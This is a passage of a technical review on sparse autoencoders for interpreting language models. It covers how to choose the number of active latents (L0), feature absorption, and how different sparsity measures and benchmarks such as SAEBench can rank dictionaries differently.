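In a language model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself, using the average absolute cosine between its directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{D(D-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If two otherwise perpendicular latents both contain some of the same feature, with weights $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of 0. For example, it is 0.04 when both weights are 0.2. The test is to train dictionaries at many values of L0 and look for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the 50-feature model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to 11 when the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped. JumpReLU dictionaries gave the same result, and their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths without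 any tuning.

The test responds to a feature that leaks into many latents, but it can miss mixing between separate pairs. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If each latent were mixed with just one other, giving 16,384 pairs with a cosine of 0.5, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise by only 0.000015. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B already give a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of about 0.017.

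High cosines can also occur when L0 is correct. Some features may be curved surfaces, or manifolds, which several latents cover like tiles, and neighbouring tiles would point in similar directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for latents with extremely similar neighbours. It did not find a very large fraction of them in language-model dictionaries, but it did find a meaningful fraction in dictionaries for the image model Inception-v1. A few close neighbours per latent would hardly change $c_{\text{dec}}$, which averages over all pairs, so this is a minor problem unless the overlap is widespread.

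### An elbow near 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 was low. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, as in the toy model, while the Gemma curve had a long, shallow stretch that contained its lowest point. As L0 decreased, both curves reached an elbow at about 200, just before the sharp rise. Scores on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a concept, peaked at about the same L0.

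On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the public dictionaries they surveyed have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most are too sparse. The dictionaries in *Llama Scope*, with 50 active latents, and *Qwen-Scope*, with 50 or 100, would also be too sparse by the estimate of 200, but that estimate comes from a few layers of two small models and may not apply to others.

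The agreement with sparse probing is encouraging but not decisive. On the Gemma layer with the shallow curve, the test's own rule would choose the minimum. The main reason to prefer the elbow is that probing peaks there, so probing isn't a fully independent check. Good probing scores also don't prove that a dictionary has found the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of their dictionaries at or near random values during training, and these dictionaries scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

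Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding the best value. They recommend it mainly where no labelled tests exist, such as for models of biology or chemistry. An automatic search that slowly lowers L0 during training until $c_{\text{dec}}$ starts to rise worked well on toy data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat above the elbow and reacts slowly to changes in L0. Description length can also guide the choice of L0, but only among dictionaries with nearly equal error.

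### One average for thousands of latents

JumpReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries behaved alike at low L0, but at high L0 the JumpReLU dictionaries had a much lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ and did better at sparse probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK applies one cut-off to all latents.

They measured how strongly training inputs projected onto each decoder direction in BatchTopK dictionaries. If a latent mixes many features, almost every input should project onto it at least weakly, which gives a wide spread around zero. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but the distribution also had a large hump of strong projections. They interpreted this to mean that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

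Mean L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so if every latent fires exactly when its feature is present, mean L0 must equal the true L0 of those features. But the two can also be equal when half the latents fire too often and the other half too rarely. Matching the true L0 is therefore a necessary but weak condition for a dictionary to be correct in this sense.

Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary can have the correct L0 and still miss most features. Their synthetic data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and they gave each dictionary the right width and L0. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text,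 TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them frequent features.

These data are much harder than the toy model in *Sparse but Wrong*, where 50 perpendicular features fit easily into 100 dimensions. They also give a reason not to expect BatchTopK results to carry over to TopK. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because its strict limit on every sample allows fewer alternative solutions. The small tilts described by the theorem may still be present, since a latent can lean noticeably towards other features and still have a high cosine similarity with its own.

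### Choosing L0 when the features are known

*SynthSAEBench* is closer to language models than either of these toy settings. Its 16,384 features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies, with a true L0 of 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents in five designs, at L0 values from 15 to 45, and none recovered the features well. They used F1 to score each latent as a detector of its closest feature. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). The best, a Matryoshka dictionary, reached about 0.88, compared with an average of 0.974 for simple classifiers trained with the correct labels.

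Raising L0 improved recall but worsened precision, so even when all the true features are known, the best L0 depends on how recall is weighed against precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mostly used an L0 of 25 for their follow-up experiments on these data because it seemed to suit most designs, although the true L0 is 34.

An L0 of 34 would be the wrong target for a dictionary of 4,096 latents in any case, because most of the features have no latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a dictionary of only 25 latents in their 50-feature model. The 25 most frequent features have a combined L0 of 7.6, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near that value rather than near 11. The latents were also cleanest there, although they still contained some of the missing features. The correct L0 therefore rises with width. If language models have more features than any dictionary has latents, as both papers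 assume, each width has its own correct L0.

Width may also matter more than L0. To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what chance would produce. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, and some remained at 65,536. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 had little effect. That result is weaker evidence against the later paper than it seems, because the test adds latents, which relieves a shortage of width but not a limit on how many can fire.

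### Does text have a definite number of active features?

All the synthetic experiments are built to satisfy the first two premises, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they did not study features that violate them. Some concepts in language models appear to lie on circles. Suppose the days of the week are seven points on a circle in a plane. A dictionary with one latent per day uses one latent at a time, while a dictionary with four latents, pointing both ways along two axes, needs two for most days. Both reconstruct every day exactly, so "the number of active features" could be one or two.

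Hierarchies cause the same difficulty. In the earlier example of animals and birds, L0 was 0.10 or 0.15 depending on whether a bird also counted as an animal, though the reconstructions can be identical. *SynthSAEBench* has a definite true L0 because it counts a parent feature and its child as two. No one has set such a rule for a language model, and the activations alone may not determine one.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tests more directly whether an activation is a sum of discrete features. If it is, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". In a toy model with known features, sufficiently wide dictionaries behaved this way. The researchers then put up to five adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns and compared the latents active on the noun. The nouns lost some latents that had been active without the adjectives. This counts against the additive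 picture but doesn't refute it, because the dictionary may have caused the loss. A dictionary with too low an L0 would have to drop some latents to make room for others even if the language model's own features added up.

Even when activations are sums of feature directions, recovery of those features is guaranteed only under narrow conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes two recent sets of proofs. One assumes that features are extremely sparse and that no two directions have a positive inner product, which rules out related concepts with similar directions. The other analyzes an approximation of the loss that is valid only when features are sparse enough.

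Even if a dictionary had a correct average L0, that average wouldn't determine how many latents each token needs. Stępień and colleagues report that the number of latents SoftSAE learns to use for an input closely follows the complexity of the image or text. This is consistent with different inputs containing different numbers of features, but it can't show that the learned number equals the number of features in the input.

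The case against a very low L0 depends less on these premises than the case for one correct value does. It requires only that a dictionary sometimes has to leave out something present in the activation, and that what it leaves out is correlated with the latents that fire. Both conditions are likely to hold for text at an L0 of 10, whether "animal" and "bird" count as one feature or two.

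## What interpretability asks of a sparsity measure

Even a dictionary that matched a model's own features would not suit every use equally well. Researchers use dictionaries to interpret a model's activations on individual tokens, work out what a latent represents, change the model's behaviour and trace its computations. Each use requires a different quantity to be small.

| Aim | What should be small | Closest measure |
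|---|---|---|
| Reading one token | Latents to inspect | The token's L0, thresholded L0 or effective count |
| Understanding one latent | Variety of inputs that activate it | Firing frequency, as a rough guide |
| Editing behaviour | Latents that must change together | None that uses the codes alone |
| Tracing computation | Latents with a real effect on the output | An effective count of effects |

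L0 fits the first aim best. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set out five requirements for a dictionary. Four of them concern the match between latents and concepts, such as having one latent for each concept. The fifth, that few latents are active per input, does not follow from the others. A dictionary could match concepts perfectly and still activate thousands of meaningful latents on one token, and nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms. (Adding up the latents' explanations also assumes independent additivity.)

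Firing frequency is a poor guide to the second aim because it measures how many tokens a latent fires on, not how many kinds of token. In an example from Zhang and Wang, a latent fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. It might be active on 0.01% of tokens, yet it has two unrelated meanings, while a latent for nouns fires far more often and has only one meaning.

Editing depends on how a concept is spread across the dictionary. Suppose a concept is split among ten latents, so that exactly one fires on each token where the concept appears. The ten add only 1 to the L0 of each such token, but removing the concept everywhere means changing all of them. Tracing depends on the effects of latents, which activations don't measure. The entropy-based count of effects on the correct next token is suited to tracing, and ablation sparsity measures something related, how many outputs one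 latent changes.

### Does a lower L0 make latents easier to interpret?

In 2024 Gao and colleagues ran two tests on TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 small. The first described each latent with short token patterns. A program took texts that activated the latent, cut each one to the shortest ending that still activated it at least half as strongly, and replaced any token that made no difference with a wildcard. The second test used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, and found the single latent that best predicted the answer in each task.

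As $k$ rose, the patterns described the latents less well. The classification scores improved at first and then declined, and the latents' effects on the output became sparser. These trends did not hold at $k = 512$, where many latents were dense. Still, the best $k$ for understanding a latent seemed to be smaller than the best $k$ for the other aims.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the latents' activations with values predicted from the patterns and ran GPT-2 on the resulting reconstructions. GPT-2 predicted text best when the dictionary was wide and $k$ was small. A good score on this test requires both clear latents and faithful reconstruction, but the patterns capture only simple sequences of tokens, so the test favours latents for specific phrases.

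In most later tests that used natural-language explanations, latents were clearer at lower L0. But a higher L0 does not always make latents less clear. In the dictionary that Balagansky and colleagues trained for many sparsity budgets, clarity did not decline as L0 rose.

A larger $k$ can also make latents less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* explains why rare latents in TopK dictionaries more often drop out when someone rephrases a text. As $k$ grows, the scores of the last latent kept and the first one discarded get closer, so small changes in wording could reorder the latents. The share of examples where this gap was below 0.01 rose from 10% at $k = 32$ to 54% at $k = 128$. Active latents nearest the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Meanwhile, the squared error of the widest dictionaries fell from 1.35 to 0.89. One weakness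 of the comparison is that raising $k$ also raises the average firing frequency and so changes which latents count as rare. Some rare latents may also respond to the wording itself, in which case they should drop out when it changes.

The usual interpretability scores may exaggerate the benefit of a low L0. In SAEBench, a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which of 14 passages activate the latent. Four are chosen from passages that activate it, and ten are random. If none of the random passages activates the latent, answering "no" every time is right 71% of the time. Vague descriptions can also score well, because random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a rare latent. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where the description "stop" scored highly. At a fixed width, lowering L0 makes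 the average latent rarer, which may make this test easier without making the latents easier to interpret.

A plain average over latents can also hide a problem with the strongest ones. Zhang and Wang call a latent's share of the total activation on an input its dominance. In the dictionaries they examined, the ten most frequent latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and in some over 30%. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret and more often had near-duplicates. Dominance rose as L0 fell in 17 of 18 combinations of width and design for GPT-2 small, so Zhang and Wang ask whether sparsity separates features or just concentrates activity in a few latents. Part of the rise is arithmetic, since a latent has a 1% share when 100 latents are equally active and a 5% share when only 20 are.

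The evidence suggests that, within ordinary designs, lowering L0 from the hundreds to the tens usually makes the average latent easier to describe. It does not show that the descriptions are complete, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that setting L0 too low mixes correlated features in nearly every latent.

### The best L0 depends on the task

In SAEBench, the broadest comparison, Karvonen and colleagues tested seven designs at L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. Their main results are for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The paper gives a direction for seven of its eight scores.

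| Score | What it tests | L0 it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstructions | High |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict when a latent fires | Often low |
| Absorption | Whether general latents fire wherever they should | High |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent can detect a named concept | Moderate |
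| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | High, above 400 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact and leave related facts alone | High, above 400 |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for everything and suggest 50–150 as a reasonable compromise. The entries in the table also summarise varied results. Sparse probing, for example, generally favoured a moderate L0, but the best scores with a single latent came from ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200.

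Dictionaries with a high L0 did better in editing tests, which surprised them. They suggest that when few latents can be active, each has to combine several concepts, so changing one concept disturbs the others. The RAVEL result may also have another cause. A typical RAVEL edit copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The model then runs on the dictionary's reconstruction without the error added back, which puts sparse dictionaries at a disadvantage because their errors are larger. RAVEL's score also doesn't depend on how many latents the edit changes, although a researcher would want to change few.

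SCR and TPP do limit the number of latents removed, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found neither trustworthy and advises against using them. When the test removed 50 or more latents, TPP scores fell as dictionaries trained for longer. On synthetic data, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Without these two metrics, RAVEL is the main support for an L0 above 400. Its overall score barely changed between repeated runs, but Chanin could not check it against known features because RAVEL needs a real language model.

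Sparse probing did better in this audit, especially a version with 113 datasets instead of five. But it does not penalise a latent for firing too often, because the classifier can learn its own threshold for the latent. On the synthetic data, the latents' directions still matched the true features well as L0 rose, but beyond a certain point the latents fired less accurately. Sparse probing scores tracked the directions more closely than the firing, so they may be too high for SAEs with a high L0. This also matters for the elbow near 200, because the case for it relies partly on probing.

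### Feature absorption

L0 can improve while a latent becomes harder to interpret. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent that responded to variants of "short" fired instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S", but on this word it was about five times as active as the general latent usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of the feature. Removing the second latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of its direction, removing it no longer had much effect.

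This is feature absorption, and it can occur whenever a specific feature implies a general one. Their toy model has four perpendicular features of size 1. Feature 0 is present on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each, and feature 1 occurs only with feature 0. The trained dictionary had a latent for feature 0 that did not activate when feature 1 was present, and a latent for feature 1 whose direction included both features. When feature 1 occurred independently of feature 0, the dictionary learned all four features correctly, with one latent for each.

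The next table compares the two solutions, with all directions of length 1.

| | One latent per feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Mean L0 | 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.40 | 0.20 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.35 |
| Mean L1 norm | 0.400 | 0.371 |
| Bits per sample, each latent coded separately | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Samples with feature 0 on which its latent fires | 100% | 80% |

L0 falls by exactly the frequency of the specific feature, because one latent now fires where two did before. L1 and description length also favour absorption. On samples with only features 0 and 1, the effective count drops from 2 to 1 at every order. A sparsity–reconstruction plot would show absorption as a pure gain. The one exception is a tree-structured code, as in the example of animals and birds. It describes the clean solution in 1.56 bits, slightly fewer than the absorbed solution needs when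 each latent is coded separately.

Absorption makes a single token quicker to read, since there is one latent to inspect instead of two, but it is harmful for the other aims. Someone who studies the general latent will miss its exceptions, and someone who switches it off will leave the feature in place on words like "short". A complete account of how the model spells would have to include every latent that has absorbed a first-letter feature, and Chanin and colleagues warn that there may be many more of these latents than expected.

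They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more of it at a lower L0. At low L0, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Raising L0 was only a partial remedy, because the latents then missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, although it varied by letter.

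### Codes with the same L0

If L0 captured everything that matters, dictionaries with the same $k$, width and error would be equally interpretable. *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier and colleagues' 2026 study of image models, tests this with its two penalties for TopK training, the L1-to-L2 ratio and the L1 norm of the discarded activations. Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects at least once in the batch. Without that restriction, the number of dead latents in one setting rose from 40 to 2,514.

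Their main measure, the monosemanticity score, averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs that strongly activate the latent:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled from 0 to 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ as measured by the image model. The table shows the score averaged over latents for three image models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised classifier.

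| Model and dataset | Plain, $k=32$ | Plain, $k=64$ | Ratio penalty, $k=64$ | L1 on discarded, $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.483 | 0.505 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 | 0.386 | 0.401 | 0.424 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.576 | 0.575 | 0.591 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.545 |
| Classifier, ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.239 | 0.289 | 0.309 |
| Classifier, Open Images | 0.189 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.217 |

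Among plain dictionaries, those with lower $k$ always score higher. But in five of the six rows, a dictionary trained with the L1 penalty and 64 active latents scores higher than a plain one with 32, and it also reconstructs better. So the choice of training penalty can matter more than a twofold difference in L0.

The ratio penalty makes the largest activation larger and the rest fall away faster, which lowers the effective count, whereas the L1 penalty leaves the activations that TopK keeps almost unchanged. Jacquier and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise each image's category from only its strongest few latents. For CLIP at $k = 64$, the ratio penalty raised mean accuracy over budgets of 1 to 32 latents from 0.601 to 0.725. With 32 latents, accuracy rose only from 0.809 to 0.815. The L1 penalty made little difference to accuracy.

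A concentrated code therefore helps someone who wants to read an image from its first few latents. But the largest gains in monosemanticity came from the L1 penalty, which hardly affected concentration. At equal $k$ and width, average firing frequency is also the same, so those gains would not show up in L0, in an effective count of the final code or in average firing frequency. The penalty acts on images where a latent almost fires, and these near misses don't appear in the code. This supports treating the first two aims separately, at least for image models.

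### Sparsity as a proxy

Karvonen and colleagues describe sparsity and reconstruction as proxies that researchers optimise because nobody has labels for a language model's features. On this view, a better measure of sparsity would still be a proxy, since absorption can improve all the usual measures at once. Optimising a proxy also makes it less informative. In August 2024, researchers at Anthropic worried that new designs might have a better L0 only because they optimised it more directly than L1 training does.

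To find out, they had a language model predict which of two latents a passage would activate, and which of two nearly identical sentences would activate a given latent. The newer designs did better than the L1 baseline, but the tests could not distinguish between them. Even tanh dictionaries, which had earlier contained many uninterpretable dense latents, now looked much like the rest, probably because of other changes to training. However, the researchers had chosen these tests partly because the scores improved along with the training loss, which combines reconstruction and sparsity, so the tests are weak evidence that a lower loss means better latents.

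Training can't use an interpretability test directly because it needs a measure that is quick to compute and has a usable gradient. Scoring 1,000 latents for interpretability in SAEBench takes about nine minutes, and training one of its dictionaries takes about 244,000 steps, so running the test at every step would take around four years. The language-model judge's answers also wouldn't show how to adjust the weights. A sparsity penalty takes almost no time to compute and provides a gradient for adjusting them.

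This is a good reason to train on a proxy, but not to choose the finished dictionary by one. Jacquier and colleagues train with a sparsity penalty, then choose its strength by monosemanticity on separate images, provided reconstruction gets no worse. Because the monosemanticity score depends on the image model's similarity measure, they also checked the gains against human-assigned labels, and the gains held in nearly every setting.

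## When the choice of measure changes which dictionary wins

Using L0 as a proxy would matter less if every measure of sparsity ranked dictionaries in the same order, as they all do in one simple case.

### Flat codes of equal energy

Suppose a code has energy $E$ and $k$ of its $D$ latents are active, all equally. Each active entry is then $\sqrt{E/k}$, and the formulas from earlier sections depend only on $k$, apart from constants. The last two columns give examples with $E = 64$ and $D = 16{,}384$.

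| Measure | Value for a flat code | $k = 4$ | $k = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | $k$ | 4 | 16 |
| L1 norm | $\sqrt{kE}$ | 16 | 32 |
| Lp sum | $E^{p/2}\, k^{1-p/2}$ | 8 ($p = 0.5$) | 22.6 |
| Effective count, any order | $k$ | 4 | 16 |
| Gini | $1 - k/D$ | 0.99976 | 0.99902 |
| Hoyer | $(\sqrt{D}-\sqrt{k})/(\sqrt{D}-1)$ | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Description length (upper bound) | $k(B + \log_2 D)$ | 84 bits ($B = 7$) | 336 bits |

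A larger $k$ raises every count, norm and bit total and lowers Gini and Hoyer, so all seven measures rank the codes by $k$. Thresholded L0 gives the same ranking only while the entries stay above $\epsilon$. At a fixed energy the entries shrink as $k$ grows. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the count falls from 255 to 0 when $k$ reaches 256, because each entry is then exactly 0.5 and no longer exceeds the threshold.

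Two dictionaries need equal energies (sums of squared activations) only when they are compared by L1, an Lp sum or a measure with an absolute cut-off. Their energies will be roughly equal if they reconstruct the same inputs equally well using nearly orthogonal, unit-length directions. Once the scales match, the choice of measure can change which dictionary ranks as sparser only if their activations are uneven, their widths differ, or their latents fire in different patterns over tokens.

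### Codes P and Q on every measure

P (four entries of 4) and Q (one entry of 8 and four of 0.1) have the same width and almost the same energy. If two sparsity measures rank them differently, the difference comes from how evenly the activations are distributed.

| Measure | Code P | Code Q | Sparser code |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 5 | P |
| Thresholded L0, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 4 | 5 | P |
| Thresholded L0, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 4 | 1 | Q |
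| Thresholded L0, $\epsilon = 5$ | 0 | 1 | P |
| L1 norm | 16 | 8.4 | Q |
| Lp sum, $p = 0.5$ | 8 | 4.09 | Q |
| Lp sum, $p = 0.05$ | 4.29 | 4.67 | P |
| Latents holding 99% of the energy | 4 | 1 | Q |
| Effective count $N_1$ | 4 | 1.29 | Q |
| Effective count $N_2$ | 4 | 1.10 | Q |
| Gini | 0.99976 | 0.99992 | Q |
| Hoyer | 0.992 | 0.9996 | Q |
| Description length, 7 bits per value | 84 | 105 | P |
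| Description length, 5 bits per value | 76 | 19 | Q |

Thresholded L0, the Lp sum and description length can each rank either dictionary as sparser, depending on $\epsilon$, $p$ or the precision. Like L0, the effective count ranks P as sparser if its order is below about 0.11. The ranking depends on how much an entry of 0.1 counts. If each large entry counts as one latent and each small one as a fraction $w$, P scores 4 and Q scores $1 + 4w$, so Q is sparser whenever $w$ is below 0.75. L0 sets $w$ to 1, and a threshold of 0.5 sets it to 0. The threshold of 5 ranks P as sparser again, but only because it discards all of P's entries.

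### Uneven activations: ReLU against JumpReLU

The published ranking of ReLU dictionaries is the most vulnerable to this problem because they can have many tiny activations. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that BatchTopK recovered the most loss below an L0 of 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most designs recovered similar amounts, but p-annealing and ReLU still recovered less.

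In the comparison on Pythia-160M in *Beyond SAEs*, ReLU left 16% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of about 32, and TopK left 10%. Results from a smaller model give a rough estimate of how many of ReLU's active latents would have to be negligible for it to match TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M that left 32% of the variance unexplained at $k = 16$, 24% at $k = 32$ and 9.6% at $k = 128$, so each doubling of $k$ removed between 25% and 37% of the error. If the same relationship holds on Pythia-160M, TopK would leave 16% unexplained with only 10 to 16 latents. ReLU would therefore match TopK if half to two thirds of its active latents could be deleted without harm. That seems unlikely, because deleting half the active latents in the earlier Pythia-70M experiment made the language model's predictions worse.

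Shrinkage could also explain the gap. Chaudhry and colleagues report that the plain L1 design lost up to about 25% of the reconstruction's magnitude at an L0 of about 22. Shrinking a reconstruction by a quarter can lower the variance it explains from 90% to 84%, the same drop as from TopK to ReLU on Pythia-160M. Rescaling ReLU's reconstructions before comparing them would show how much of its deficit is due to shrinkage.

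### Different widths: narrow against wide

*Gemma Scope* includes dictionaries with widths from 16,384 to 524,288 for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstruct more faithfully at a given L0. The next table shows how the narrowest and widest would rank on other measures if both had flat codes with an L0 of 50.

| Measure | Width 16,384 | Width 524,288 | Sparser |
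|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| Effective count | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| Gini | 0.9969 | 0.9999 | Wide |
| Hoyer | 0.952 | 0.992 | Wide |
| Description length at 7 bits per value | 1,050 | 1,300 | Narrow |

Gini rises so much with width that the wide dictionary could have almost 1,600 active latents per token and still score as sparser than the narrow one with 50. To tie on description length, the wide dictionary has to reach the same error with 40 latents. By the exchange rate above, its error at an L0 of 50 must be about 8–13% lower than the narrow one's. Each doubling of the width is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of active latents by 4–5%.

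A wide dictionary that wins on both L0 and bits can still be worse to use. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. They trained all widths on the same number of tokens, so the wide dictionaries may also have been less fully trained.

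### Different patterns over tokens: TopK against BatchTopK

Even flat codes can change places when the number of active latents varies between tokens. Suppose one dictionary uses 50 latents on every token, and another uses 10 on half the tokens and 94 on the rest. Mean L0 is 50 for the first and 52 for the second, so the first is sparser. But if every token has the same energy, the L1 norm of a flat code grows with $\sqrt{k}$, which averages 7.07 for the first dictionary and 6.43 for the second. L1 therefore ranks the second as sparser, and so does the average Hoyer score. (If energy rises in proportion to the number of active latents, L1 agrees with L0 again.)

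A result in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* limits how much a varying count can change the reconstruction. Apply TopK and a fixed threshold to the same pre-activations, with the threshold set so that the number of latents it keeps, $N$, averages $k$. Let $H_m$ be the reduction in squared error from adding the $m$-th strongest latent. The average errors of the two rules then differ by at most

$$c_\gamma\, \sup_m \lVert H_m - \lambda \rVert_{L^\gamma}\, \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(N)}$$

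where $\lambda$ can be any constant, $\gamma$ is any number above 2, and $c_\gamma$ depends only on $\gamma$. Because $N$ averages $k$, the latents that the threshold adds on some tokens balance those it removes on others. If every latent reduced the error by the same amount, the gains and losses would cancel. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard token, the hard token gains two latents that reduce its error by 18, and the easy one loses two that increase its error by 5. Averaged over both tokens, that is the whole difference of 6.5 between the errors of 9.5 and 3.

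On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK's error was 2–6% lower than TopK's at an L0 between 32 and 128. By the same exchange rate between latents and error, TopK would need only 3–16% more latents to catch up, or 33 to 37 instead of 32. If the horizontal axis showed the 90th percentile of L0, TopK would win if BatchTopK's 90th percentile exceeded 37 at a mean of 32. This is plausible, because Bussmann and colleagues saw single tokens with more than 80 active latents. On an axis showing the median, BatchTopK's lead would grow if most tokens used fewer latents than the mean.

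### Real dictionaries on more than one measure

These estimates use a conversion rate from one small model because studies that score the same dictionaries on several sparsity measures seem to be rare. The existing ones mainly compare dictionaries by mean L0 and report the other measures as secondary results.

The study that introduced JumpReLU is the most informative. In it, Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored JumpReLU, Gated and TopK dictionaries by mean L0, firing frequency and the uniformity of the latents' effects. It left out ReLU dictionaries, so it cannot settle the dispute about tiny activations. At an L0 of about 70, the frequency histograms of JumpReLU and TopK had a small extra peak of very frequent latents, which Gated dictionaries lacked, but Gated dictionaries had more latents that fired on 1–10% of tokens. The ranking by number of frequent latents therefore depends on whether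 the cut-off is 1% or 10%. TopK stood out on the uniformity of effects, while Gated and JumpReLU behaved almost identically except at one site.

Human raters in the same study judged latents from the three designs to be similarly interpretable, but their ratings could not show whether the extra peak matters. They rated 405 randomly chosen latents. Fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, so the expected number of such latents in the sample was below 0.25.

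Chaudhry and colleagues compared TopK with their own design, AEN-SAE, which uses an L1 penalty whose strength varies by latent and a small penalty on energy. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on Pythia-70M and averaged the figures over three training runs.

| | TopK | AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L0 | 128.0 | 127.5 |
| Variance explained | 90.4% | 85.4% |
| Dead latents | 12.0% | 3.1% |
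| Gini | 0.903 | 0.670 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.755 | 0.899 |
| Share of activation in the top 10% of latents | 86.1% | 48.2% |

The Gini and entropy figures must describe how total activation is shared across the dictionary. They cannot be scores for single tokens, because a token with 128 of 4,096 latents active has a Gini index of at least 0.969 and a normalised entropy of at most 0.583. Chaudhry and colleagues count a low Gini index as good here, but someone who read it as a measure of code sparsity would conclude that TopK is much sparser at the same L0. If they divided the entropy by its maximum, the pooled effective counts are about 530 latents for TopK and 1,770 for AEN-SAE.

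TopK therefore wins on reconstruction and AEN-SAE on use of the dictionary, with L0 practically tied. The lead in dead latents also depends on L0, since at about 16 TopK had fewer of them (2.3% against 6.6%). The TopK dictionaries lacked the extra loss term that normally revives dead latents, so a standard version might have used more of its dictionary. (The paper attributes AEN-SAE's even use of latents to stronger penalties on highly active ones, but its formula penalises those latents less.)

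Jin and colleagues score the same vectors by Hoyer, Gini, L1 and an energy-based effective count. This is close to what a comparison of dictionaries needs, but their vectors are a language model's hidden states rather than SAE codes. SAEBench records the share of frequent latents alongside L0. Three SAEBench authors also explored an evaluation based on description length, but that evaluation is not one of the benchmark's eight scores.

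### A protocol for disputed comparisons

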